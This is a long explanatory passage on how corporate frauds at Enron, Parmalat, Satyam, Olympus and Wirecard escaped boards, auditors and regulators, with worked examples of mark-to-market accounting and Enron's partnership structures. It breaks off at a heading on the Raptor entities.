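# Corporate frauds that boards and auditors could not follow, from Enron to Wirecard

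## What are boards and auditors meant to catch, and what makes a fraud hard to follow?

Accounting fraud is the deliberate misstatement of a company's accounts to deceive the people who rely on them, such as shareholders and lenders. It often goes together with theft, but theft takes something out of the company, while a misstatement such as an invented sale makes the company look richer than it is. Between 2001 and 2020, accounting frauds destroyed or badly damaged the energy trader Enron in the United States, the dairy group Parmalat in Italy, the outsourcing firm Satyam in India, the camera and endoscope maker Olympus in Japan and the payments processor Wirecard in Germany. Senior managers ran all five frauds, which lasted for years even though each company had a board of directors, an outside auditor and a securities regulator.

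### Who checks a company

Shareholders own a listed company but do not run it. They elect a board, which appoints managers who know far more about the business than the shareholders or the board do. Economists call the resulting difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the shareholders) hires an agent (the managers) whose interests differ from its own and most of whose work it cannot see. Published accounts exist partly to give shareholders information they lack, but the managers write the accounts, and their pay and jobs often depend on the figures. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the Malaysian edition of the international audit standard on fraud, lists the usual pressures on managers, such as a profit target that may be unrealistic, pay that rises with results, and the need to obtain a bank loan.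 Shareholders therefore need overseers, which here means the directors, external auditors and regulators whose job is to check management.

The board has the widest duties. American directors review strategy, choose and pay the senior executives, evaluate the outside auditor and oversee the accounts, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Courts group their legal obligations under obedience (keeping within the company's charter and the law), loyalty (not putting personal interest above the company's) and care (diligence and prudence). The duty of care is fairly lenient, because under the "business judgment rule" most states leave directors broad discretion over decisions made in good faith, unless there is evidence of fraud, gross negligence or other misconduct. Directors may also reasonably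 rely on what managers and experts tell them, according to the legal publisher FindLaw, although handing a task to a committee does not free the full board of its duty. In practice, most of what directors read comes from the managers they are supposed to check.

The audit committee, the group of directors who review the accounts and deal with the external auditor, matters most here. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to require that the committee's members be independent and that it have a procedure for complaints about the company's accounting, according to an SEC summary of the rule. The committee is also "directly responsible" for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*.

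External auditors see more than directors do. They can ask for ledgers, contracts and invoices, question staff, and write to the company's banks and customers. The company pays their fee, which makes the auditor another agent whom the shareholders cannot easily watch. Under *AS 1000* (2024), the general audit standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which polices US audit firms, an auditor has an obligation to protect investors that goes beyond any relationship with management or the audit committee. The standard replaced rules that the accountants' own professional association had written and the PCAOB had adopted in 2003 as an interim measure, according to the SEC notice on the change.

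Regulators are furthest from the company. They read what it publishes and can investigate and punish, but they do not repeat the audit, and they often need someone to point them to a problem. According to the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*, tips and referrals from the public are important sources for its inspectors and enforcement staff.

### What an audit promises

Management prepares the accounts, and the auditor tests them and gives an opinion. In a clean opinion, which American auditors call "unqualified", the auditor states that the accounts as a whole present the company fairly in all material respects, meaning in everything large or important enough to influence an investor's decision. A clean opinion is not a forecast that the company will survive or a judgement that its managers run it well.

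An auditor's opinion rests on a standard of proof called reasonable assurance. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, since most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". Part of the reason is that checking everything would cost too much. A large company may issue a million invoices a year, and its auditor will examine some of them, concentrating on the areas where a misstatement seems most likely, and draw a conclusion about the rest. Sampling works well for honest mistakes, because nobody has hidden them. But a finance director who has sat through ten audits knows roughly where the auditor will look, and can put a false entry somewhere else or have the paperwork ready.

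Auditors also lack an investigator's powers, such as searching premises, and IFAC did not expect them to be experts in spotting forged documents. The edition of its auditing standards that took effect at the end of 2009 let an auditor accept records as genuine unless there was reason to believe otherwise. It also warned that when there are signs of fraud risk and "a single document, of a nature that is susceptible to fraud" is the only support for a material figure, the auditor should consider whether that is enough evidence. This warning is directly relevant to Parmalat, Satyam and Wirecard.

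Fraud by senior managers is harder to detect than fraud by employees, because managers can alter the records or override the controls that would stop a junior clerk. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants warns that when several people collude, false evidence may look persuasive to the auditor. Standard-setters have differed on how far auditors should allow for this. IFAC held that auditors cannot be expected to disregard their past experience of managers' honesty, though believing managers are honest never excuses weak evidence. The PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither honesty nor dishonesty.

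A missed fraud therefore does not prove a bad audit. IFAC states that the later discovery of a misstatement does not by itself show that the auditor broke the standards. That depends on which procedures the auditor carried out and whether the evidence justified the opinion, so the limits of auditing do not excuse an auditor who settled for less than persuasive evidence. Critics have long complained that the profession leans on those limits. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, responded in its 2025 revision of the fraud standard by moving the auditor's duties to the front and separating them from the passage on what an audit cannot do (IAASB, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, 2025). The revised text covers accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026,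 too late for any of the five cases.

### Profit, cash and the gap between them

Most of the information in a set of accounts is in three statements, which the SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) explains. A balance sheet lists what the company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on one date, and the difference belongs to the shareholders. An income statement deducts costs from the period's sales to arrive at profit. A cash flow statement shows the money that came in and went out over the same period.

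Profit and cash differ because accountants normally record a sale when the company makes it, whether or not the customer has paid. The part of reported profit not yet received or paid in cash is called accruals. Suppose that in one year a firm spends 60 in cash making machines and sells them for 100. Customers pay 70 before the year ends and still owe 30. Now suppose the finance director adds a sale of 20 to a customer who does not exist.

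| | Honest accounts | With a false sale of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 120 |
| Costs, all paid in cash | 60 | 60 |
| **Profit** | **40** | **60** |
| Cash from customers | 70 | 70 |
| **Cash flow** | **10** | **10** |
| **Accruals (profit minus cash flow)** | **30** | **50** |
| Owed by customers at year end | 30 | 50 |

In the second column, profit has risen by half while cash has not moved. This is plausible, since many growing companies have customers who pay late. Accruals also depend on judgements, such as which customers will pay and how long a machine will last, so a range of figures is often reasonable. An outsider who thinks a figure is too high may have no fact that disproves it.

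Accruals should sum to zero over the life of a firm, as Chan, Jegadeesh and Sougiannis point out, so profit that managers pull forward into one year tends to reverse in another. The invented customer will never pay. If the real business stays the same and the finance director wants to report a profit of 60 again, the director must record another false sale of 20, while the old one remains unpaid. After five years the false bills come to 100. With the genuine 30, customers appear to owe 130 to a firm that reports annual sales of only 120. Writing off the old bills does not help, because each write-off is a loss that more false sales must cover. Frauds of this type therefore tend to grow, and many begin with an adjustment that the manager may regard as harmless. They can still run for years, particularly inside a company that is really expanding or that buys other businesses often enough to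 make one year hard to compare with the next.

Cash is harder to fake because the bank keeps its own record of it. The finance director could hide the unpaid bills by recording that the customers had paid. Profit would then appear to turn into cash as it should, and anyone who looked only at accruals would find nothing odd. But the books would show 100 in a bank account that does not hold it. An auditor can check by asking for a bank confirmation, in which the bank reports a client's balances directly to the auditor. To avoid being caught, the director would have to forge the bank's reply, recruit somebody to send a false one, or keep the auditor from asking the bank at all.

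### Disguised transactions and invented assets

A manager can also bring in real cash and misdescribe it. Suppose the same firm owns a warehouse recorded in its books at 5. It sells the warehouse for 20 to a partnership that the finance director controls, and signs a separate promise to buy it back for 22 a year later. The bank will confirm that the 20 arrived. The accounts show a profit of 15 and no debt, but in substance the firm has borrowed 20 for a year at ten per cent and made no profit. This is a disguised transaction, a real deal arranged so that the accounts misstate what it does. Enron's partnerships fall into this category, as does most of Olympus's scheme to hide its losses.

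An invented asset is cash or business that appears in the accounts but does not exist. Parmalat, Satyam and Wirecard all reported large bank balances that did not exist. In its list of techniques for getting round a company's controls, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants separates recording fictitious journal entries from structuring complex transactions to misrepresent the company's position.

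Only the disguised transaction is complex in itself. To expose the warehouse deal, someone must read two contracts together, find out who controls the partnership, and know the accounting rule that separates a sale from a loan. Each document may be authentic, and a lawyer may have approved each step. But a US appeals court held in 1969 that compliance with accounting rules is not necessarily conclusive, and that the "critical test" is whether the accounts as a whole fairly present the company's position. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quoted that ruling against Enron's board. Applying the test requires someone who understands the whole arrangement. Expertise alone will not be enough if the buy-back promise is in a side letter that the auditor never receives. IFAC counts dealings with related parties among the areas where the limits of an audit matter most.

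An invented bank balance is easy for a board or auditor to understand, because the money is either there or not. Fraudsters may surround it with complicated stories about trustees and foreign subsidiaries, but the check is the same as for a corner shop. The check fails when the confirmation is forged or false, or when the auditor does not insist on a genuine one.

### The five cases

The sizes below are rough and measure different things (debts and losses in some rows, missing cash in others), so they can't be used to rank the frauds.

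| Company | Country | Year of exposure | What managers hid | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | United States | 2001 | Debts and losses, placed in outside partnerships | Billions of dollars of off-the-books activity |
| Parmalat | Italy | 2003 | That a large bank account did not exist | About €4 billion in that one account |
| Satyam | India | 2009 | That most of its reported cash did not exist | About $1 billion of cash |
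| Olympus | Japan | 2011 | Old losses on financial investments | More than ¥100 billion, over $1 billion |
| Wirecard | Germany | 2020 | That cash supposedly in Asian trust accounts did not exist | €1.9 billion |

After each collapse, directors and auditors faced the same question of whether they had been unable to understand what was going on or had understood enough and failed to act. If they could not understand it, companies need overseers with more expertise, and perhaps simpler businesses. If they saw the problem and did nothing, more expertise will change little, and the remedy is to improve their independence, incentives or courage. Forged evidence complicates the question, because an overseer can understand a bank balance and still believe a forged letter confirming it.

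The Senate Subcommittee found that Enron's board had seen numerous signs of questionable practice over several years "but chose to ignore them". A political body reached that verdict after a public scandal, so it needs testing against the information the directors had at the time. Still, lack of training would be a weak excuse for the board, because the chairman of its audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and a dean emeritus of Stanford Business School.

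## How did Enron book profits it had not yet earned?

Enron began in 1985 as a gas pipeline company. As the US government deregulated energy, the company moved into trading, including contracts to supply gas at agreed prices for years ahead. A supplier would normally record the profit on such a contract as it delivered the gas, but Enron wanted to record all of it on the day it signed.

Enron used mark-to-market accounting, which means recording a contract at its estimated current value. Under this method, a company estimates what the contract will earn over its whole life, discounts that sum because the money will arrive later, and books the result as profit at once. Every quarter it repeats the estimate and books any change as a further profit or loss.

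### The SEC's agreement

On 11 June 1991 Enron wrote to the SEC's chief accountant about its new trading subsidiary, Enron Gas Services, headed by Jeffrey Skilling, who later became Enron's chief executive. Enron argued that trading gas contracts was like trading securities, so the subsidiary should also mark its contracts to market, which few companies outside finance did at the time. It attached supporting letters from its external auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young.

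SEC staff exchanged at least eight letters with Enron about its proposal to use mark-to-market accounting and met its representatives twice. At one point they suggested that Enron publish mark-to-market figures alongside its ordinary accounts until it was clearer how reliable the estimates were. Enron resisted, replying that its figures would not depend much on subjective judgement. In January 1992 the SEC got a new chief accountant, Walter Schuetze, whom *Fair value in financial reporting* (Gwilliam and Jackson, 2007) describes as a passionate supporter of recording assets at current value. On 30 January his office told Enron that it would not object to the proposal.

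In his letter, he relied on Enron's assurances that it would use market prices where they existed and otherwise base its models on objective data such as actual bids and offers, and that the auditors could verify the results. Two weeks later Enron wrote back that it would also apply the method to 1991, a year earlier than the SEC had agreed. The SEC apparently did not reply.

The SEC staff understood that the main danger was a company choosing its own values, and they set conditions to guard against it. According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (2002), the staff never checked whether Enron was meeting those conditions, and the agency had no procedure for doing so. They left the models to Andersen without finding out whether Andersen had tested them.

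### A ten-year contract, worked through

Suppose Enron signs a contract on the last day of the year and expects it to earn $10m a year for the next ten years. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, those ten payments are worth $67.1m today, so Enron books a profit of $67.1m that year, before receiving any cash. The only profit left to book in later years is the remaining $33m or so, which is interest that builds up as each payment gets closer.

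Now suppose the trading desk raises its estimate of the margin to $12m a year. The contract's value rises to $80.5m and Enron books another $13.4m, again with no new cash. For two years the customer pays as expected. Then energy prices move, and Enron has to accept that the remaining eight years will earn only $5m each.

| Event | Profit booked ($m) | Cash received ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing, margin put at $10m a year | 67.1 | 0 |
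| Margin raised to $12m | 13.4 | 0 |
| Two years of payments at $12m | 12.4 | 24 |
| Margin cut to $5m for the last eight years | −40.2 | 0 |
| Eight years of payments at $5m | 11.3 | 40 |
| **Whole contract** | **64.0** | **64** |

Over ten years, total profit must equal total cash. But Enron books more than the whole profit before the first payment arrives, and later reports a $40m loss on a contract that is still making money.

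Mark-to-market accounting also makes growth harder to sustain. If a company signs one such $10m-a-year contract every year, ordinary accounting shows annual profit rising from $10m to $100m over ten years. Under mark-to-market accounting, profit starts at $67m and rises slowly to the same $100m. To keep growing at the pace investors expect, the company must sign bigger contracts each year or raise its estimates on old ones. If it wants the profit booked on signing to grow by 15 per cent a year, after five years it has to sign twice as much business annually. A write-down makes this harder, because new deals must first make up for the loss.

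### Why outsiders could not check the value

Anyone can look up a price for gas to be delivered next winter, but prices for distant years are harder to find. In *Correspondence from Chairman W.J. "Billy" Tauzin and Chairman James C. Greenwood*, a memorandum by two senior SEC officials, Herdman and Martin (2001) wrote that forward prices can be observed for about three years ahead, and that broker quotes are often available for four or five. Within that range, companies should value similar contracts similarly. Beyond it, a company has to estimate prices itself, and the accounting rules of the time did not specify how.

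In the ten-year example, the last five years supply $27m of the $67m, so about 40 per cent of the profit booked at signing depends on prices that nobody can look up. For a twenty-year contract with equal payments, the share from after year five is nearly 60 per cent. Enron's models also needed assumptions about interest rates and the pace of deregulation. An outsider would have needed the contract, the model and a better forecast to challenge the profit figure.

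Enron's staff had reasons to make optimistic estimates. A former employee of the retail energy business told Senate investigators that the people who closed deals received bonuses based on the deals' full estimated value. A former manager on a wholesale trading desk alleged that Enron set its forecasts of future prices too high and then raised them further, often at the end of a quarter, to produce income. Former staff made these claims after the collapse, and the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court did not hire valuation experts to test the trading book. Gwilliam and Jackson quote a former manager of Enron's trading software who recalled that "we were truly controlling our revenue".

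Readers of the accounts learned only that the values reflected management's "best estimate". They could see that Enron used the method widely but, as Gwilliam and Jackson point out, could not work out how much of its profit depended on the method or how subjective the values were.

### From gas contracts to power plants and video

By the end of 2000 Enron was marking to market $22.8bn of its $65.5bn of assets, about 35 per cent. It had extended the method to electricity, coal, paper and pulp, apparently without consulting the SEC again. Part of this growth was legitimate, because US accounting rules from 1998 generally accepted the method for energy trading contracts and required it for those that met certain tests.

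The rules gave less support to Enron's use of the method for "merchant assets", the stakes in energy and technology businesses that it intended to sell. Enron compared itself to a venture capital fund, which may record its investments at current value. The bankruptcy examiner called that position aggressive. In March 1998 Enron paid $10m for shares in an internet provider, Rhythms NetConnections, which then went public. By June 1999 the stake was worth $260m, and Enron recorded it at that value. The value came from the stock price rather than a model, but Enron could not collect the gain it reported because it had agreed not to sell before November. It sold the whole holding in 2000 for about $50m.

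Profits on power projects relied more on estimates. In the second half of 1999 Enron booked $65m on a contract to supply gas to a power station at Cuiabá in Brazil, though neither the station nor its pipeline was finished. Sutton Bridge, a power plant due to open in 1999, added to Enron's profit for 1997, according to a JP Morgan analyst quoted by Gwilliam and Jackson.

The Blockbuster venture was the most extreme case. In July 2000 Enron announced a twenty-year exclusive agreement with Blockbuster, the video rental chain, to deliver films to homes on demand. Enron lacked the technology to do this commercially, and Blockbuster did not hold the rights to the films. Andersen valued the arrangement at between $120m and $150m. Its appraisers assumed how many households would sign up and discounted the resulting cash at 31 to 34 per cent, a rate that allows for a high chance of failure. Such an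 estimate might have helped an investor decide whether to risk money on a start-up, but Enron used it to record a profit. It sold a 45 per cent interest for $57m to a special-purpose entity, a separate legal entity set up for a narrow task and left out of Enron's accounts, and booked $53m of profit.

In March 2001 the two companies ended the exclusive agreement. Enron announced that it would talk to other suppliers of films and games, raised its estimate of the venture's value, and booked another $58m through a similar sale. No contracts followed, and by late summer Enron had decided to close the business. It had reported a total of $111m of profit over two consecutive quarters from a venture that proved worthless.

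Enron's retail business sold companies long-term deals to supply and manage their energy. In February 2001 it announced a fifteen-year, $1.3bn agreement with the drug maker Eli Lilly. KPMG Consulting valued Enron's interest at $39.7m by estimating Lilly's energy savings over that period and discounting them at about 8.5 per cent, close to the interest rate on a sound company's debt. The examiner objected that this rate treated the savings as almost certain. If the savings were spread evenly, a rate of 15 per cent would have cut the value by about 30 per cent. Enron sold the interest to another outside entity for $38m, nearly all of the $40m in profit before interest and tax that the retail business reported that quarter.

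In both deals Enron kept the risk by promising to take on the buyer's gains and losses, and it had an outside firm's valuation. Gwilliam and Jackson consider such valuations one of the main weaknesses in the system, since the appraisers earned large fees and were frequently very optimistic. They concede that a bad outcome does not prove a valuation was unreasonable at the time. But an overseer could have asked in 2000 for the facts about Blockbuster's film rights and Enron's technology, which did not require a forecast.

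### Profit without cash

According to O'Reilly's *Expanding Gas Marketing*, Enron's gas unit made profits of $147m in 1992 and $169m in 1993, but some of that profit existed only on paper, which left the unit short of cash. By 2000 unrealised trading gains, profits that Enron expected to collect in later years, made up more than half of the $1.41bn pre-tax profit it reported. That proportion does not prove manipulation, since Dynegy, a rival energy trader, reported a similar one.

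In October 2000 managers told the finance committee of Enron's board that new energy and communications investments usually brought in little cash or profit for one to three years. Their presentation, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, concluded that Enron had to sell shares in these investments to grow. So the directors knew that the business consumed cash.

Anyone who compared Enron's reported profit with its reported cash would have found nothing wrong, because the company had inflated both. The court's examiner recalculated both figures for 2000.

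| Enron, 2000 | As reported | Examiner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | $979m | $42m |
| Cash flow from operations | $3,010m | −$154m |

Two techniques account for most of the difference in cash. Enron took about $1.5bn in bank loans and arranged them to look like advance payments for energy, and it raised almost $1.2bn by selling assets to outside entities in deals like the Blockbuster one. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, saw the loans as a way to bring cash forward to match profits. Even the $42m may be too high, because the examiner did not test the values in the trading book.

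### The write-downs

Enron recorded gains more readily than losses. A partnership that it half owned held 12 million Enron shares, and when they rose in early 2000, Enron booked $126m of the increase as profit. A year later the shares had fallen, but Enron did not record its $90m portion of the loss. It also used partnerships called the Raptors to hide falls in the value of its merchant assets. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) concluded in *Report of Investigation*, which Enron's board commissioned, that such deals had overstated profits by almost $1bn in little more than a year. Enron's retail business would have had to report large losses by spring 2001 if the company had not moved that business's energy-price risk into the much larger wholesale division. After the bankruptcy, Enron got permission to abandon 700 retail contracts as a burden.

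In April 2002, under new management, Enron disclosed in a filing that it might have to write down as much as $24bn of assets, more than a third of the total it had reported at the end of 2000. This figure does not measure false profit, because Enron also had $19.9bn of trading liabilities offsetting its trading assets, and bankruptcy itself destroys value as customers leave and forced sales fetch low prices. The analyst Robert Haldeman has argued from the missing assets that Enron must have overvalued its trading book. Gwilliam and Jackson treat his argument as suggestive, for much the same reasons.

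*Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003) states that Enron's own bankruptcy advisers judged that the company was insolvent by the end of 1999, nearly two years before it collapsed.

### The case for current values, and the later rules

An asset's fair value is its estimated current price. The usual alternative is to record what the company paid, which can also mislead badly. In the 1980s many American savings and loan institutions kept investments on their books at the original price long after the value had dropped, which concealed how weak the institutions were. Memories of that affair helped persuade the SEC staff to agree to Enron's request. Cost accounting also lets managers choose when to report a gain, because they can sell the winners and keep the losers. The bankruptcy examiner did not blame fair value accounting itself, and thought it arguably gives investors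 better information than cost does for assets whose prices change often.

The research Gwilliam and Jackson review supports fair value mainly where an active market exists. Share prices track values taken from active markets more reliably than values from thin markets or a company's own models. Studies disagree about whether managers abuse their discretion over valuations. One found little sign that Danish banks manipulated values to avoid regulators, while another found that companies raised their property valuations before borrowing.

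According to Lacoursière's *A mark-to-market u-turn*, American rule-makers stopped companies in 2002 from marking energy contracts to market unless the contracts were derivatives, whose value depends on the price of something else. A 2006 standard then sorted fair values by the evidence behind them. Level 1 covers quoted prices in active markets for the identical item, and Level 2 covers adjusted prices for similar items. Level 3 covers values based largely on the company's own estimates, such as those for the last years of the worked contract.

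American companies must now disclose how much they hold at each level. For Level 3, they must also explain how the total changed over the year, including the gains that went into profit, and give figures for the main assumptions that no market can confirm. IFRS 9, the international rule on financial instruments, goes further on the point that mattered most at Enron by generally barring companies from booking a profit on the day they sign a contract whose value depends on such assumptions.

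These rules would have exposed how much of Enron's profit came from its own models. Gwilliam and Jackson doubt that disclosure alone would have been enough, because outside firms had endorsed most of the important valuations and analysts asked few questions about what Enron did disclose. A missing write-down is also harder to spot than a new gain, because it leaves the accounts unchanged.

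## How did Enron's partnerships hide its debts and losses?

Enron's new businesses needed more money than they brought in. Borrowing more in its own name would have put Enron's credit rating at risk, and its trading business depended on that rating. Issuing new shares would have spread its profit over more shares. Enron therefore moved assets and borrowing into separate legal entities, many of them partnerships, and left those entities out of its accounts.

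Representative Peter Deutsch put the number of Enron's partnerships at 4,000 at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002). Powers and colleagues investigated only the few that Enron's own employees ran, but news about those few destroyed investors' trust in late 2001. The investigators' evidence has gaps because Fastow, the finance chief who ran the most important partnerships, refused to answer most of their questions, and Andersen did not let them interview its staff.

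### The 3 per cent rule

Consolidating an entity means including its assets, debts and results in a company's own accounts. Under American rules, a company normally had to consolidate an entity it had set up and financed. It could leave out a special-purpose entity only if an independent owner controlled the entity and invested equity, the money that takes the first losses, worth at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets. That equity had to stay at risk throughout.

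The 3 per cent figure came from the SEC's staff, who meant it as a minimum. Much of the guidance had grown out of property deals in which an entity buys a building and rents it to a single company. Enron used such a deal for its Houston headquarters. Suppose the entity buys a building for $100m, with $3m from an outside investor and $97m from a bank. If the building loses $10m in value, the investor loses the whole $3m and the bank loses the other $7m. If Enron has guaranteed the bank's loan, as lenders often required, Enron covers the $7m instead. Yet Enron's balance sheet does not include the $97m debt.

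The investor's own stake had to remain at risk, so the entity failed the test if anyone guaranteed that stake or repaid it early. Control was harder to judge because there was no fixed measure. Accountants looked at details such as whether the other investors could remove the manager.

### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. CalPERS contributed $250m in cash and Enron contributed $250m of its own shares. They controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it.

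In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger fund and agreed to buy out its share of JEDI for $383m. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to bring JEDI's debts onto its balance sheet. Fastow offered to run an entity, Chewco, that would take CalPERS's place. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow and was too junior for that requirement to apply, ran it instead.

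Enron looked for outside investors in Chewco but found none. Chewco borrowed $240m from Barclays Bank, with a guarantee from Enron, and took a $132m advance from JEDI, the partnership it was buying into. Kopper and a friend supplied $125,000 of the remaining $11.5m, which was almost exactly 3 per cent of the total, and Barclays supplied the rest through two shell companies. The documents were worded so that Barclays could treat its share of this money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity, which was not unusual at the time.

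The deal failed the test because Barclays also wanted security. On 30 December 1997 JEDI paid $6.6m into accounts that the bank could draw on if Chewco's backers did not repay it. Barclays could then lose no more than $4.8m, so outsiders had at most about 1.25 per cent of Chewco's capital at risk. Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from the start.

Anyone with the rule and the agreement about the $6.6m could have seen this without a valuation model. An Enron officer signed that agreement and later claimed not to remember it. Andersen's chief executive testified that his firm had known that a bank supplied the $11.4m but not that the bank held cash as security. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this testimony. If it is true, Andersen lacked one document, like the auditor in the warehouse example who never sees the buy-back letter.

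The mistake is odd because it would have been cheap to avoid. With another $6.6m genuinely at risk, Enron would have had a much better case for keeping JEDI's debt, about $700m at the end of 1997, off its balance sheet. Powers and colleagues could not tell whether staff had been careless or had put their own interests first.

Kopper profited when Enron bought out Chewco in March 2001. He and his friend ended up with more than $10m on their $125,000 investment. Jeffrey McMahon, then Enron's treasurer, recalled that he had proposed a payout of $1m and that Fastow then told him that he and Kopper had settled on $10m. Six months after the buyout, Enron paid Chewco another $2.6m towards its tax bill, although Enron's lawyer had told Fastow that Enron did not owe the money.

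Enron also used JEDI, a partnership it managed for a yearly fee, to report income early. In March 1998 it relabelled 80 per cent of the fee a "required payment" and immediately booked $25.7m for the years up to 2003, although the cash it would receive had not changed.

### LJM1 and the Rhythms hedge

In June 1999 the board allowed Fastow to remain Enron's chief financial officer while running a partnership that would do business with the company. He named the partnership LJM, later known as LJM1, after the initials of his wife and children.

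The partnership's first task involved Enron's shares in Rhythms NetConnections, which Enron could not yet sell. If their price fell, Enron would have to report a loss. A company in that position might buy a hedge, a contract under which an outsider takes on the risk for a fee. But the stake was so big and so hard to sell that a commercial hedge would have been impossible or very expensive.

Enron had another source of value. It held contracts to buy its own shares from an investment bank at a fixed price, and the shares had since risen well above that price. Accounting rules generally bar a company from reporting a rise in its own shares as profit. Fastow and Ben Glisan, an Enron accountant, designed a structure to put that value to use:

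1. Enron gave LJM1 3.4m of its own shares, worth about $276m on the market. LJM1 agreed not to sell most of them for four years, and so the parties valued them at $168m. In return it gave Enron an IOU for $64m.
2. LJM1 passed 1.6m of the shares, with $3.75m in cash, to a new entity called Swap Sub.
3. Swap Sub gave Enron the right to sell it 5.4m Rhythms shares at $56 each in June 2004.

If Rhythms became worthless, Swap Sub would owe $302m. It had $3.75m in cash and Enron shares valued at $80m. On the first day, the right it had granted was already worth $104m, about $20m more than its assets. An entity whose liabilities exceed its assets has no equity, so Swap Sub appears to have failed the 3 per cent test from the start. Andersen admitted in 2001 that it had been wrong to pass Swap Sub. Some calculations in Andersen's files value the Enron shares at their full market price, without the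 discount for the ban on selling them, which may explain the error.

Early in 2000 Enron's accountants asked Vincent Kaminski, head of the company's research group, whether Swap Sub could pay what it owed. His team estimated a 68 per cent chance of default. Kaminski recalled the accountants replying that they had suspected this.

Enron ended the arrangement that spring on terms that favoured Fastow's side. It gave up rights worth $207m and paid about $27m in cash. In return it took back its own shares, which would have been worth $234m if they could have been sold freely. Powers and colleagues valued them at about $161m because a ban on selling them was still in force, so Enron gave away more than $70m. Fastow had told the board that he would not profit from any rise in Enron's shares. But his family's foundation put $25,000 into a partnership with an interest in the settlement and received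 $4.5m about two months later. Glisan and an Enron lawyer each put in $5,800 and received about $1m.

### LJM2, Whitewing and the year-end sales

Fastow set up a much larger fund, LJM2, in October 1999. About fifty investors, including banks and a teachers' pension fund, promised most of its $394m. The sales document said his access to information about Enron's assets would "contribute to superior returns". Within Enron, the argument for LJM2 was that a buyer who already knew the assets could act faster and at lower cost.

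Enron sold seven assets to the two LJM partnerships in the second half of 1999, mostly just before the accounts closed. It later bought back five of them, some within three months. The partnerships made money on every deal, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

For example, Enron wanted to take a power plant at Nowa Sarzyna in Poland off its balance sheet by the end of 1999 but could not find a buyer. On 21 December LJM2 paid $30m for a 75 per cent interest, and Enron booked a gain of about $16m. On 29 March 2000 Enron and a partnership called Whitewing repaid LJM2 $31.9m, giving it a return of about 25 per cent a year.

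A small sale to LJM1 allowed Enron to book part of its $65m profit on the Cuiabá gas contract in Brazil. Enron owned 65 per cent of the company building the power station, and it could not mark the contract to market while it controlled that company. In September 1999 it sold LJM1 a 13 per cent stake for $11.3m, declared that it had lost control, and booked the profit. The project then had serious technical problems. Enron still bought the stake back in August 2001 for $14.4m, which gave LJM1 the highest return the agreement permitted, although the agreement did not require Enron to pay that much.

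These sales resemble the warehouse deal, in which a promise to buy back turns a sale into a loan. An employee who worked on the Cuiabá sale said Fastow had told her Enron would buy the stake back if no other buyer appeared. Skilling gave a more innocent explanation, that Enron's Brazilian staff had misled LJM1 about the project. Powers and colleagues found some evidence of unwritten promises in three of the sales, but not enough to settle the matter. Some deals look genuine. In June 2000 Enron sold LJM2 unused fibre-optic cable at a gain of $54m, and telecoms companies later bought all of it.

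Whitewing was repeatedly the counterparty in these deals. Enron was a partner in Whitewing but did not include its accounts in its own, and the LJM partnerships bought interests connected with it. In December 1999 Enron wanted to cut its holding in a trust called Yosemite so that it would not have to disclose the holding in its annual report. A Whitewing affiliate lent LJM2 $35m, which LJM2 used to buy Enron's certificates in the trust. LJM2 immediately passed the certificates to the affiliate, which cancelled the loan. LJM2 earned a $100,000 fee for briefly owning them. The contracts are dated late December, but the money apparently moved on 28 February 2000.

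Senator Peter Fitzgerald described the wider practice at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Collapse of Enron* (2005). Speaking in anger two months after the bankruptcy, he said that partnerships paid Enron inflated prices for doubtful assets with money from lenders and investors, who often relied on Enron's guarantee or its shares. His account does not fit the fibre-optic sale, but it fits the four entities called the Raptors much better.

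### How a Raptor worked

By late 1999 Enron had large paper gains on its investments in technology and energy companies, and Skilling wanted to protect them. Glisan led the design of a bigger version of the Rhythms structure, with Andersen's accountants closely involved.

Enron transfers some Enron shares, with a market value of 100, to an entity. The entity agrees not to sell them for three years, so both sides value the shares at 65, and the entity gives Enron an IOU for that amount. The entity then promises to cover any fall in the value of Enron's investments. Enron counts the shares at their full price when it works out how much the entity can pay, which leaves 35 to cover losses after the IOU.

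| What happens | Value of the entity's shares | Owed for the shares | Owed for investment losses | Left over or short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments fall by 30, Enron's shares hold steady | 100 | 65 | 30 | 5 left over |
| Investments hold steady, Enron's shares fall by 20 | 80 | 65 | 0 | 15 left over |
| Investments fall by 30, Enron's shares rise by 20 | 120 | 65 | 30 | 25 left over |
| Both fall, by 30 and by 20 | 80 | 65 | 30 | **15 short** |

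In the first row, Enron reports a loss of 30 on its investments and a gain of 30 from the entity, so its profit does not change. But the entity can pay only with the shares Enron gave it, and whatever is left over also goes to Enron because the outside investor has already received its return. Enron ends with the shares it started with and an investment that has lost 30, as if the entity had never existed. A bank that had sold Enron a real hedge would have paid the 30 out of its own money.

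In the last row, the entity cannot pay in full, so Enron may count only 15 of the 30 as a gain and must report the other 15 as a loss. A genuine hedge is most useful when a company is in trouble, but this one failed then because the same bad news could push down both Enron's investments and its own shares.

### The four Raptors

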